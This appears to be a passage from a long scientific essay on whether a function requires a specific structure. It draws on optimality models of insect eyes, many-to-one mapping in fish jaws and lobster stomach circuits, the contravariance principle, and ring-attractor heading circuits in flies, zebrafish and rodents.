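In 1979 Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait as an adaptation. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangular surfaces left over where arches meet beneath a dome. The mosaics on them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the same mistake when they treat by-products of growth and ancestry as adaptations. They also argued that biologists protect this approach from refutation by trying another adaptive explanation when one fails, and by proposing a compromise with some other goal when a trait seems less than ideal.

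The fruit fly's facets show how easily this can happen. They are too wide for the sharpest image, which could be explained by saying that the eye is also built to catch light. That explanation is probably right, but if each species can balance the two goals differently, any facet width will be optimal for some balance. The added goal is testable only if it predicts something new, such as wider facets in species that fly at dusk.

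Defenders of optimality models reply that a model with no adjustable parameters can fail. Barlow's insects could have had facets of the same width at every size, and Laughlin's cells could have responded equally to all contrasts. Heras and Laughlin calculated how an insect should divide its resources between lenses and photoreceptors to capture the most information, and their own model's predictions partly failed. The energy cost of photoreceptors is poorly known, and varying it within a plausible range changed the best photoreceptor length by as much as 90%. Most measured lengths fell within the resulting range of predictions, but this is weak support because the range is so wide. The predicted facet widths and angles hardly depended on the energy cost, so they were a better test, and most measured values were larger than predicted. Heras and Laughlin concluded that the eyes were not optimal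 for capturing the most information.

They also found that the peak of performance is broad. One of the eye's dimensions can vary threefold while the eye still captures at least 95% of the maximum information. They use this to argue that the eyes are efficient even though they miss the optimum. The argument is reasonable because the breadth comes from the calculation, not from a new assumption. But the breadth also makes efficiency harder to disprove, and it weakens any claim of necessity, because the task doesn't force a single design if designs that differ this much perform almost equally well.

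### Best among the listed designs

An optimum is the best design in a listed set, for a stated goal and under stated limits. The formula D = √(λR) assumes that the eye is compound, so it can explain why a bee's facets are about 25 µm wide but not why the bee has a compound eye.

In Heras and Laughlin's model, a camera-type eye captures far more information than a compound eye that uses the same total resources. It is about ten times as efficient at the size of a fruit fly's eye, and about 100 times as efficient at the size of a dragonfly's. Insects may have kept compound eyes because their ancestors had them and the intermediate forms would see worse, or because compound eyes have advantages that the model leaves out, such as a very wide view from a small head. Either way, an insect's facets can be close to the best possible size for a compound eye, even though compound eyes are far from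 the best type of eye by the model's measure.

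## Looking for other structures that do the same job

Looking for other designs that do the same job tests necessity more directly than an optimality model does. Biologists often find such designs, because most functions depend on several parts, and different combinations of parts can perform the same function equally well. This relation is called many-to-one mapping.

Wainwright (2007), in *Functional Versus Morphological Diversity in Macroevolution*, gives the example of a muscle that turns a bone around a joint. The force at the far end of the bone is

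output force = muscle force × (input lever ÷ output lever)

The input lever is the distance from the joint to the muscle, and the output lever is the distance from the joint to the far end. A muscle that pulls with 8 units of force at a lever ratio (input divided by output) of 0.5 produces an output force of 4 units. A muscle half as strong with a ratio of 1 produces the same output. Wainwright argues that any function that depends on three or more such quantities will have many solutions, and that most functions that matter to an animal depend on at least three.

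If Wainwright is right, good substitutes are common, and repetition alone cannot take the argument from task to structure.

### Four links in a fish's jaw

The best-studied case is the jaw of wrasses, a large family of mostly reef-dwelling fish. It contains a four-bar linkage, in which pivots join four rigid links into a closed loop. One link is part of the skull and stays still. When the fish opens its mouth, the lower jaw (the input link) turns, and the loop passes the movement on to the maxilla (the output link), which pushes the upper jaw forward. The remaining link, the coupler, completes the loop. Biologists summarise the result as kinematic transmission:

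KT = angle the maxilla turns ÷ angle the lower jaw turns

A higher KT gives more movement but less force. Fish that chase elusive prey tend to have a higher KT than fish that scrape algae, according to Muñoz, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Strong biomechanical relationships bias the tempo and mode of morphological evolution*.

Linkages with very different shapes can have the same KT. In a parallelogram, for example, opposite sides always turn through the same angle, so KT is 1 whether the parallelogram is long and thin or nearly square. KT depends on the proportions of the links, not on their overall size, and four lengths give three independent proportions. Requiring a particular KT at a given jaw position removes one degree of freedom, which leaves a two-dimensional surface of shapes with that KT.

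In *Many-to-One Mapping of Form to Function*, Wainwright, Alfaro and colleagues (2005) simulated linkages evolving on family trees of 500 species. Diversity in shape was only loosely related to diversity in KT (R² = 0.25). They also selected for the same KT from three different starting shapes. The resulting jaws worked alike but had similar shapes only if they had started with similar shapes. So if several related lineages evolve the same jaw, the task may have fixed only the KT, and their similar starting points may have fixed the shape.

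Real wrasses also vary in this way. Alfaro, Bolnick and Wainwright (2004) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Complex Biomechanical Systems* that species with equivalent jaw function may have distinct jaws. Several species have a KT of 0.8 but differ in how much movement the linkage passes to the nasal bone. Their jaws are equivalent for one function but not for the other, so anyone who says they do the same job has to specify which job.

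Evolution seems to use less of this freedom than the geometry allows. Muñoz and colleagues reconstructed jaw evolution in 101 wrasse species and found three well-supported shifts in KT. Razorfishes and the Creole wrasse both reached a higher KT with a shorter output link, and the Creole wrasse also evolved a longer input link. The *Anampses* wrasses reached a lower KT with a shorter input link. None of these shifts involved the coupler, whose length has little effect on KT in wrasses. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Mechanically Complex Systems* (Muñoz 2019) adds that a system that is very sensitive to a few of its parts can behave almost as if only one structure would work.

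Field evidence agrees with the simulations. *Many-to-one form-to-function mapping weakens parallel morphological evolution* reports the effect in its title from a test in 16 pairs of lake and stream populations. The decline with evolutionary distance that Ord and Summers found did not clearly extend to different forms serving the same function. Biologists often reported such cases among both close and distant relatives. Part of that contrast follows from the definitions, since two species can match in function alone more easily than in both function and form.

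### Twenty million model circuits

Many-to-one mapping also occurs in nerve circuits. In lobsters and crabs, a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) searched systematically for different ways to produce it. Their model has a pacemaker neuron, which fires in bursts without any input, and two follower neurons called LP and PY. In the normal rhythm, the three burst in the order pacemaker, LP, PY. The seven synapses connecting them are all inhibitory, so a follower fires when it rebounds from inhibition.

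Prinz and colleagues gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of electrical conductance). They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mix of ion channels. Six of these ten choices had five options and the other four had six, so the number of possible circuits was

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

They simulated every one and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

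| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measured features of the rhythm within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 features also within 10% of one chosen medium-speed circuit | 633 | 0.003% |

The 452,516 circuits that matched the lobsters' rhythm had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Even among circuits with nearly identical rhythms, most synapses varied over the whole range.

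The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of the matching circuits and is also weak in real animals. Keeping this synapse weak may therefore be necessary, at least for circuits of this type. Recordings from lobsters alone could not have distinguished this feature from the others, because a feature that all lobsters share may simply be inherited.

But all 20 million circuits had the same basic plan, which included a pacemaker. The search therefore shows that the rhythm does not require one particular group of settings, but it can't show whether the rhythm requires a pacemaker. It also doesn't show how much real circuits vary. *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* mentions measurements of two- to six-fold variation in single components of the same neuron, which is considerable but far less than the model allowed. In *Models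 wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues examined the conclusion against their own recordings and models and considered the question still open.

### How owls and gerbils locate sounds

Barn owls and some small mammals both locate a sound partly from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears, but they appear to use circuits of different designs, not just one design with different settings. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure this difference in arrival times. Nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals from each ear by different amounts, and each neuron in a row fires most when signals from both ears reach it together. The position of the most active neuron then indicates the direction of the sound. In 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described a circuit of this kind in the barn owl.

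Small mammals seem to use a different code. In 2001 David McAlpine and his colleagues reported that many neurons in guinea pigs respond most strongly to time differences larger than the animal's head normally produces. These neurons would make a poor map of directions, but their activity rises steadily as a sound moves from one side to the other, so the brain could find the direction by comparing the total activity in its two halves. Recordings from gerbils fit this idea, although researchers still disagree about how mammals create the delays.

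The two animals may not face quite the same task. In a gerbil, a sound's arrival times at the two ears differ by at most about 130 microseconds in either direction. One cycle of a 500 Hz tone lasts 2,000 microseconds, so the full range covers 13% of a cycle. A barn owl's range is about 250 microseconds in either direction, and it can use tones of 6,000 Hz, whose cycles last 167 microseconds. That range covers three cycles, so the activity of a neuron tuned to such a tone would rise and fall three times as the sound moved from one side to the other. Comparing two totals would therefore leave the sound's position ambiguous.

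In 2004 Harper and McAlpine calculated that the best code depends on the size of the head and the pitch of the sound. If each animal has the best code for its own head size and the pitches it hears, the pair is not a counterexample to the claim that the task forces the structure. But Köppl and Carr later found evidence of an owl-like map in chickens, which have small heads and mostly hear low pitches. This suggests that ancestry also influences the code, and that both codes can work at low pitches.

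### Which differences count

Philosophers call this problem multiple realization. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical to a particular physical brain state, because an octopus could presumably feel pain with a very different brain than ours. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the sciences in general. For example, people can pay with coins, banknotes or cheques, so the laws of economics do not correspond to laws about one kind of physical thing.

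Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro object that many supposed examples of different structures doing the same job don't count, because the differences don't matter to the function. In Shapiro's example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull a cork in the same way, while a corkscrew with two winged levers and a waiter's corkscrew pull it in different ways. They argue that two things realize a function differently only if they differ in the features that perform it, and by more than the ordinary variation within a kind.

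By this standard, most of the stomach circuits are probably one design with different settings, while the owl and the gerbil are better candidates for two designs. Red flowers are harder to classify. *Rapid floral syndrome convergence in Penstemon through independent genetic variation* describes four species that separately evolved red, hummingbird-pollinated flowers. Three make pelargonidin pigments and the fourth makes cyanidin, yet their petals reflect light in broadly similar ways. The difference is relevant because the pigments produce the colour, but the pigments are close chemical relatives.

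In testing a claim of necessity, whether the claim rules out a difference matters more than whether the difference counts as multiple realization. The model circuits that produce the stomach rhythm with a weak synapse from PY to LP are counterexamples to the claim that the rhythm requires a strong one, but they aren't evidence against the claim that it requires a pacemaker.

### The reply that harder tasks have fewer solutions

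Supporters of necessity can reply that simple functions have many solutions but demanding ones have few. In the lever example, if muscle force cannot exceed 10 units and the lever ratio cannot exceed 1, many combinations of force and ratio produce an output of 4, but only one produces 10. *Ubiquity of many-to-one mapping in functional traits* reports simulations in which far fewer structures produced extreme values of a function than moderate ones.

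Cao and Yamins argued in 2024 that, for networks of a fixed size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and any two of those solutions should be more alike. They called this the contravariance principle. If this is right, artificial networks and brains might resemble each other because both do difficult tasks.

Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, tested a similar idea by simulating the evolution of gene regulation. Each simulated species had 50 regulatory genes, and their activity determined its traits:

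CX = z

Here, x lists the activity of each gene, z lists the traits, and C contains the effect of each gene on each trait. Selection favoured one value for each of a chosen number of traits. With two genes and one trait, the requirement might be x₁ + x₂ = 10, which has infinitely many solutions, including (2, 8) and (6, 4). If a second trait requires x₁ − x₂ = 2, only (6, 4) remains. In the same way, each trait added to the simulation generally removed one dimension from the space of solutions.

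Jiang and colleagues ran 20 lineages for each set of selected traits. When the lineages started with different patterns of gene activity, selection on a few traits left the patterns different, but selection on many traits made them more similar. When the lineages all started alike, their patterns diverged more as the number of selected traits rose, but were more similar again when that number was high.

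Jiang and colleagues suggest that this could explain deep homology. Distant lineages may build eyes with the same regulatory genes because a limited set of genes offers few ways to build anything so complex, even if their common ancestor had no simple eye. But all the simulated lineages inherited the same 50 genes with the same effects, so in Powell and Mariscal's terms this would still be Gouldian repetition. When the effects of the genes could also evolve, the lineages' gene activity was less similar. Lineages under selection on many traits also tended to finish with lower fitness, so they were becoming alike without fully solving the problem.

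### A proof for networks without spare units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for artificial networks arranged in layers. A unit's response is nonlinear, which means that it is not simply proportional to its input, and a unit counts as used if the task depends on that nonlinearity. Suppose a layer has d units, and no network of the same general design can do the task with fewer than m used units in that layer. Suppose also that a linear transformation, plus a constant shift, converts one network's activity into the other's, both at this layer and at the next. Then

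share of units that match one to one ≥ m/d

If the task requires 90 units, the theorem guarantees a match for at least 90% of the units in a 100-unit layer, but only 9% in a 1,000-unit layer.

According to a second theorem, if two minimal networks match in this linear sense at their last layer, and the task is hard enough, they must also match at every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergent evolution is "probably inevitable" when tasks are strong enough. The theorems explain why a match in one place should spread to others. But they assume that the networks already match somewhere and have similar layers, and they guarantee much less for networks with many spare units. They don't show that a network with a quite different design would have to match.

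### Counting parts and requirements

The jaw studies suggest that complexity lets structures differ, and the gene simulations suggest that it makes them alike, but complexity means something different in each. A more complex jaw has more parts to adjust, while a more complex set of traits imposes more requirements. With n adjustable quantities and k independent requirements, the solutions usually form a space of n − k dimensions. The contravariance argument assumes that n stays fixed while k rises. Real lineages can also increase n, for instance by duplicating genes, so they may meet a harder task without losing any freedom.

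Fewer solutions are not necessarily more similar. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) argues that a few very different solutions can be more varied than many nearly identical ones. For example, the equation x² = 9 has only two solutions, 3 and −3, which have opposite signs.

The stomach models can still vary widely under a strict requirement. The last row of the table has more than 6,000 times fewer circuits than the first, yet most synapses still vary over their whole range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for another model of the rhythm. A stricter requirement on timing left only one type of rhythm, but seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

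A task can also fix one part of a structure and leave the rest open. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to produce four rhythms. In most training runs, the units for the slowest rhythm stayed largely separate, but the other three rhythms shared units in different ways from run to run. How similar networks become can also depend on the training set-up, not just the task. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023), networks that learned the same task had very similar internal activity if their output weights were small, and visibly different activity if those weights were large.

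The contravariance principle is a good reason to expect more similarity when a task's requirements increase and nothing else changes. But it doesn't specify how hard a task must be before only one structure can do it, so it can't replace a search for alternatives.

### How to search, and how to report finding nothing

A search for alternatives could go as follows:

1. Write down the task, the limits, the performance that counts as success and the differences that would make a structure count as an alternative.
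2. Include candidates with different designs as well as different settings. To test whether a rhythm requires a pacemaker, some circuits must lack one.
3. Sample candidates at random to estimate how common solutions are, then use optimisation to find rare ones. An optimisation program starts with a poor candidate and repeatedly improves it. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes a search of this kind that collected 100 different models of the stomach rhythm.
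4. Look at distant lineages and engineered devices, which may use designs that the modeller has not considered.
5. Sort the successes by how they work. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) does this for 400 trained networks, partly by how they behave outside the range of their training.
6. Test the successes again under new conditions, because two structures can perform equally well in one test and differently in the next.

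An alternative that passes all these tests counts against necessity even if it exists only in a computer and evolution could never reach it.

If a search finds no alternatives, researchers should report how many it could have missed. The formula for an unbroken run of successes also applies to an unbroken run of failures. If none of N randomly chosen candidates works and N is large, we can be 95% confident that less than about 3/N of all candidates would work. For 20 million candidates, the limit is about 1.5 in 10 million, so if there are a trillion possible circuits, as many as 150,000 could still work.

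Some solutions are too rare to find by random sampling. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* reports that model stomach circuits that keep their rhythm across a range of temperatures are virtually impossible to find at random, but that optimisation finds them. A researcher who had only sampled at random might have concluded that no such circuits exist.

The 3/N limit does not apply to optimisation, because optimisation does not sample candidates evenly. The researcher can instead measure how often the program finds a known alternative when given no information about where it is. If each independent run has a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. An unknown alternative may be harder to find, so the chance of missing one is probably higher.

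A report might then say that ten runs found no three-neuron circuit that kept the rhythm within the lobsters' range without a pacemaker, and that each run had a 30% chance of finding a known alternative of another kind. Readers could then see that nobody had yet tried four-neuron circuits.

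## A full test: circuits that track heading

An animal that leaves its nest in the dark can get back only if it keeps track of which way it is facing. In 1990 Jeffrey Taube, Robert Muller and James Ranck described cells in the rat's brain that could help with this. Each of these head-direction cells fires when the head points in one direction. Birds, fish and insects have similar cells, and the usual explanation for all of them is a ring attractor. The claim to test is that any brain that tracks heading needs a ring attractor.

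The claim could mean any of three things:

- Loop of states: as the animal turns, its brain activity passes through a closed loop of patterns.
- Circuit: connections between the neurons hold the activity on that loop.
- Anatomy: the neurons physically form a ring.

### A bump that can rest at any angle

The model gives each of N neurons a preferred heading θ, spaced evenly round the circle. In the version that Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) use in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the input h to neuron j changes as follows:

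τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ Wⱼₖ φ(hₖ) + c

Wⱼₖ = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + v sin(θⱼ − θₖ)

Here φ(h) is a neuron's firing rate, which is zero when h is negative and equal to h otherwise. Wⱼₖ is the strength of the connection from neuron k to neuron j, and τ sets how quickly the neurons respond. Every neuron receives the same constant input c, so c carries no information about heading.

Suppose the animal is not turning, so v = 0, and let J_E = 4 and J_I = −2. Neurons with the same preferred heading then excite each other with a strength of 2. Neurons 60° apart have no effect on each other, and neurons on opposite sides of the ring inhibit each other with a strength of 6. A group of neighbouring neurons can therefore keep itself active while silencing the rest. This produces a single bump of activity, whose position on the ring represents the heading.

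The bump can rest at any angle because the weights depend only on the difference between two neurons' angles. Moving the whole activity pattern round by one neuron leaves the equation unchanged, so if the bump can rest at one neuron's angle, it can rest at any other's. With many neurons, these angles are so close together that the bump can rest practically anywhere. The connections restore the bump's shape if noise distorts it, but nothing moves the bump back if noise shifts it along the ring, so errors in heading build up.

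When the animal turns, the sine term strengthens the input on one side of the bump and weakens it on the other. The input is shaped like a cosine, and for small ε, cos x + ε sin x is close to cos(x − ε), the same curve shifted by ε. In a large network the bump moves at a speed of v/(τJ_E), so the distance it travels is proportional to the total turn. In a brain, the sine term could come from two more sets of neurons, one for left turns and one for right, that pass the bump's activity back to the ring with a small shift.

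### Flies on a ball and in the air

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball. When the fly turned, the display around it turned to match. They imaged the neurons now usually called E-PG neurons. The branches of these neurons divide a doughnut-shaped part of the central complex, in the middle of the insect brain, into 16 wedges.

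In 15 flies that saw a bright stripe, the neurons produced a single bump about 82° wide, which followed the stripe. A more complicated scene still produced only one bump, so the neurons were not simply mapping what the fly saw. In 11 flies walking in darkness, the bump kept following the fly's turns, although it missed very small or slow ones and gradually drifted.

These flies also stood still 499 times, for 6.7 seconds on average. By the time a fly set off again, the bump had moved by about 1° on average, but with a standard deviation of 44°, or roughly two wedges. The memory was therefore unbiased but not very precise, and it sometimes lasted more than 30 seconds. As Seelig and Jayaraman acknowledged, these results do not show that connections between the neurons hold the bump in place, because each neuron might be able to stay active by itself.

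Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* by creating artificial bumps. They held flying flies in place and used a laser to activate E-PG neurons at a chosen spot on the ring. As the new bump formed, the old one faded. When they switched the laser off, the new bump settled to a normal size and either stayed put for several seconds or drifted slowly. If each neuron had been maintaining its own activity, the old bump should have survived. A circuit in which the most active neurons silence all the others would also leave only one bump, but that bump should sometimes jump to a distant place, whereas the bumps that moved in this experiment drifted gradually.

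The experiment is good evidence for a ring attractor in the fly, but Kim and colleagues point out that many network structures could produce one. They compared cosine weights, like those in the equation above, with narrow excitation between neighbours and uniform inhibition of the rest, and the narrow version fitted better. For example, the laser power needed to make the bump jump 90° did not differ significantly from the power needed for 180° (P = 0.102). Failing to find a difference is weak evidence on its own, but the estimated strength of the input also matched the narrow version.

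*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a second population of neurons that supplies the turning signals and, through its connections with the E-PG neurons, moves the bump as the fly turns. In the flying flies, however, the bump persisted in darkness but seldom followed their movements, perhaps because the tether removed the usual sensations of turning. The circuit can therefore store a heading without updating it.

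Researchers now have a map of the connections in the fly's brain, so they can test whether the details of the wiring matter. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) built a 155-neuron model of the heading circuit. The map does not include properties such as how excitable each neuron is, so Liu tried 400 settings of six unknown quantities.

| Wiring | Settings that held a bump | Best memory score (1 is perfect) |
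|---|---|---|
| Real | 42% | 0.88 |
| Turning neurons shuffled | 10% | 0.70 |
| Outputs of one inhibitory cell type shuffled | 5% | 0.75 |
| Whole circuit rewired | 0% | below 0.29 |

The last column averages the results from each wiring's five best settings. This is fairer than using settings chosen for the real wiring, which would put the others at a disadvantage. The fly's circuit clearly depends on its pattern of connections. But the alternatives were random rearrangements of the fly's own parts, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a differently designed circuit could track heading.

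### Sleeping mice

In mammals, head-direction cells lie in several brain regions and do not form a visible ring, so neuroscientists look for a loop in the cells' activity instead. If they record from 30 cells, the firing rates at any moment define a point in a space with 30 dimensions. A ring attractor should keep these points close to a loop in that space. Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues (2019) set out two further predictions in *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit*. Activity that leaves the loop should quickly return to it, and equal turns should move the activity equal distances along it.

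Finding a loop while a mouse is awake proves little, because heading is itself circular. If every cell's firing depends on heading, the combined activity will trace a loop even if the cells have no connections with one another. Sleep is a better test because the cells no longer follow the direction of the head. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the same one-dimensional ring in waking mice and in REM sleep. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also found a single loop in both states, but it reanalysed published recordings, so it is more a check on the method than evidence from new animals. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes the cells' represented heading as drifting during REM sleep, as a bump of activity should when nothing anchors it.

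The sleep results suggest that connections somewhere in the mouse's brain keep the activity on a loop. They do not show which connections, because the recorded cells could be copying the activity of a ring attractor elsewhere. According to Noorman and colleagues, nobody has yet been able to measure the wiring between these cells in mammals.

Work on rats supports the model's separate turning signal. Before rat pups open their eyes, their heading signal is unstable. In *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018) traced this to turning signals that are too weak (in the equation, v would be too small), so the represented heading moves less than the head does.

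### A compass of inhibitory cells

Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, found a vertebrate heading circuit whose layout is visible. They held 31 larval fish in gel, with their tails free, and imaged inhibitory neurons in the hindbrain. A median of 74 neurons per fish carried a bump of activity that moved when the fish tried to turn and otherwise stayed in place for tens of seconds. Neurons in neighbouring areas did not show the same circular pattern.

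The fish could not turn, so Petrucco and colleagues estimated its heading by adding up the turns its tail movements would have caused. Over five-minute periods, the median correlation between this estimate and the bump's position was −0.72. It was negative because the bump moved in the opposite direction to the fish's estimated turns, so it kept pointing the same way in the outside world. Each turn moved the bump by about 47°, which is similar to the turn a freely swimming fish makes.

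They also traced 19 neurons of this type through electron microscope images of another fish. The cell bodies form a rough circle, but the neurons' branches spread out along a line in a deeper part of the brain. There, neurons tuned to opposite headings appear to inhibit each other.

The fly, fish and mammal circuits therefore do the same job with different arrangements.

| | Fruit fly | Larval zebrafish | Mouse and rat |
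|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of states | Yes | Yes | Yes, in mice even in REM sleep |
| Layout | Ring | Rough circle of cells with branches along a line | Cells in several regions, no visible ring |
| Connections | Neighbours effectively excite each other, with wide inhibition | Opposite cells appear to inhibit each other | Not yet measured |
| Bump width | About 82° | About 167° | Not directly visible |

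According to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, the layout of the neurons varies even among insects, with a ring in the fly and an arc in locusts and bees. In both layouts, neighbouring neurons are tuned to neighbouring headings. An arc can still support a loop of states if activity that leaves one end reappears at the other. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* stresses that the central complex is similar across insects, with the same vertical slices and horizontal layers. The locust is therefore evidence that the circuit doesn't need a physical ring, but not that it evolved separately in locusts and flies.

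The fish's circuit is more surprising because its compass neurons are all inhibitory and cannot excite their neighbours. The equation shows that they may not need to. If J_I falls from −2 to −4 and J_E stays at 4, no connection is excitatory. Each neuron has no effect on neurons with the same preferred heading, inhibits its near neighbours weakly and inhibits neurons with the opposite heading with a strength of 8. As long as c is positive, a bump still forms, and in a large network it is exactly as wide as before. Petrucco and colleagues suggest that neurons from another region, the habenula, could excite the whole network, as c does in the equation.

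Rats may also track heading without neighbouring neurons exciting each other. Many models assume such connections in the mammillary nuclei, but *A Spiking Neural Network Model of Rodent Head Direction* notes that anatomists have found no evidence of them there. Song and Wang had already built a model without recurrent excitation in *Angular Path Integration by Moving "Hill of Activity"*. They based it on evidence that the rat's heading signal comes from a loop between the mammillary nuclei and an inhibitory region of the brainstem.

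Fish and flies may differ less in how they use vision than Petrucco's experiments suggested. In those experiments, changing what the fish saw did not affect the bump, whereas a fly's bump follows landmarks. But *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) mentions later work in which visual input did reach the fish's heading cells, apparently on the same flexible principle as in flies.

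### How few neurons are enough

The symmetry argument guarantees only as many resting positions as there are neurons. Theorists therefore assumed that an accurate ring attractor needed a large network, yet the fly's ring distinguishes few headings. When Noorman and colleagues imaged flies walking in darkness, they found no sign that the bump tended to settle at a few particular angles.

They then proved that a small network can store every angle if J_E has exactly the right value. A network of N neurons has N − 3 such values, so at least four neurons are necessary with cosine weights, though three might be enough with other weights. For six neurons, the values are 12, 4 and 2.4. At any of these values, the number of active neurons stays constant as the bump moves, because one neuron switches on at the front just as another switches off at the back.

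Between these values the bump slides towards one of six resting angles, 60° apart. Near a resting angle, the remaining distance shrinks at a rate of

(1 − J_E/J*)/τ

where J* is the next good value above J_E. If J_E is 3, J* is 4 and the rate is 0.25/τ. With a τ of 0.1 seconds, the bump would cover about 92% of the remaining distance in one second. A fly with this circuit would forget its heading almost as soon as it stopped.

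The error in J_E that the circuit can tolerate grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, and so does its resistance to noise. Nobody knows whether flies rely on such fine tuning, since their circuit has connections that this simple model leaves out. But the proof means we can't infer from an animal's small number of neurons that it must track heading in some other way.

### Independent compasses, or one old one?

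Many animals have heading cells, but few of them are independent cases. Insects inherited the central complex from a common ancestor, so flies, locusts and bees count as one case. Fish and mammals may also count as one. In fish, the heading cells lie in a segment of the hindbrain called rhombomere 1 and connect in the interpeduncular nucleus. In mammals, an inhibitory region that carries heading signals develops from the same segment and has connections to and from the same nucleus.

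Some biologists think that even insects and vertebrates, the remaining pair, inherited a related structure. Strausfeld and Hirth (2013), in *Deep homology of arthropod central complex and vertebrate basal ganglia*, argue that the central complex shares an origin with the basal ganglia, a group of vertebrate brain structures that help select and control actions. Both develop from the base of the embryonic forebrain under a similar genetic programme, and both use inhibitory circuits and dopamine to regulate behaviour. Fiore, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*, compare how the two structures select and maintain actions. Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues, in *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates*, add evidence from the genes that mark out a boundary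 in the fly's brain.

Even if this is right, it has limited bearing on heading. The claim concerns circuits for choosing actions, and the fish's compass is in the hindbrain, not the basal ganglia. If the common ancestor had a compass in its version of the central complex, vertebrates must have moved or replaced it. It seems more likely that insects and vertebrates evolved their compasses separately, perhaps from some of the same types of cell. As with *Pax6*, researchers could test this by altering the shared genes and seeing whether the compass's wiring changed to match.

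Two successes in two independent trials rule out only failure rates above 78%, at 95% confidence. A proper count would also need to include other animals that find their way home, including molluscs such as octopuses.

### Networks trained to add up turns

Artificial networks provide cases without a shared ancestor. In an early study, *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained networks of 100 units with random starting connections. Each network received its starting direction and then its turning speed at every moment, and had to output its current heading.

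After training, 88 units were active in the main network. Some, which Cueva and colleagues called compass units, responded mainly to heading. Others, called shifters, responded to heading and to turns in one direction. Compass units with similar headings excited each other, and those with opposite headings inhibited each other. When the researchers cut the compass units' connections, the bump of activity disappeared. When they cut the connections of the clockwise shifters, the bump rotated anticlockwise even without a turning signal.

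The loop was partly built into the task. The network had to report the sine and cosine of its heading, each as a weighted sum of the units' activity. During a full turn these two numbers trace a circle, so the activity had to trace one too, at least when viewed through those sums. Nothing in the task specified separate compass and shifter units, so their appearance is more informative. But their proportions depended on the training, with slow turns producing more compass units and fast turns more shifters.

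*Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) shows the same difficulty with recorded data. A model fitted to the activity of mouse head-direction cells recovered a ring attractor, but the researchers had given the model the mouse's heading as an input. A stricter test would withhold the heading, as the sleep studies in effect do.

### Which part the task forces

The loop is the easiest part to derive. If a brain gives each heading its own pattern of activity, changes that pattern gradually as the animal turns, and returns to the same pattern after a full turn, its states must form a loop. Digital devices can avoid this because their states do not have to change gradually. A phone can add up turns from its motion sensor and store the heading in degrees as a nine-digit binary number. Headings of 255 and 256 degrees are only a degree apart, but their binary forms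 differ in every digit.

The attractor requires a further assumption, which is that the brain must correct for noise. A brain could instead store heading as two numbers, x = cos θ and y = sin θ, and update them after each turn Δ:

x′ = x cos Δ − y sin Δ

y′ = x sin Δ + y cos Δ

These states also form a circle, but nothing restores the length √(x² + y²) if noise changes it. If the length shrank almost to zero, a little more noise could change the heading completely. A mechanism that restored the length would make the system a ring attractor.

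Any system that stores heading in graded activity and corrects errors without pulling the heading towards favoured angles is therefore a ring attractor almost by definition. This version of the claim is probably true of brains, but the fly, fish and mouse add little support because hardly any animal could violate it. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, argue that researchers can now rigorously claim that brains build and use attractor networks. The evidence supports this for heading in flies, but using a ring attractor does not imply needing one particular circuit. The fish's inhibitory cells suggest that neighbours need not excite each other, and the locust's arc suggests that the circuit need not form a physical ring.

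A loop can represent an animal's heading in the horizontal plane, which is a single angle, but not the tilt of its head, which adds two more dimensions. *New developments in the geometry and topology of 3D head-direction coding* (2026) notes that head-direction cells become less selective for horizontal heading as the head tilts towards upside down. A ring attractor therefore suits an animal that mostly stays upright, but one that often rolls or hangs upside down may need something more.

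## A full test: grid cells and the tracking of position

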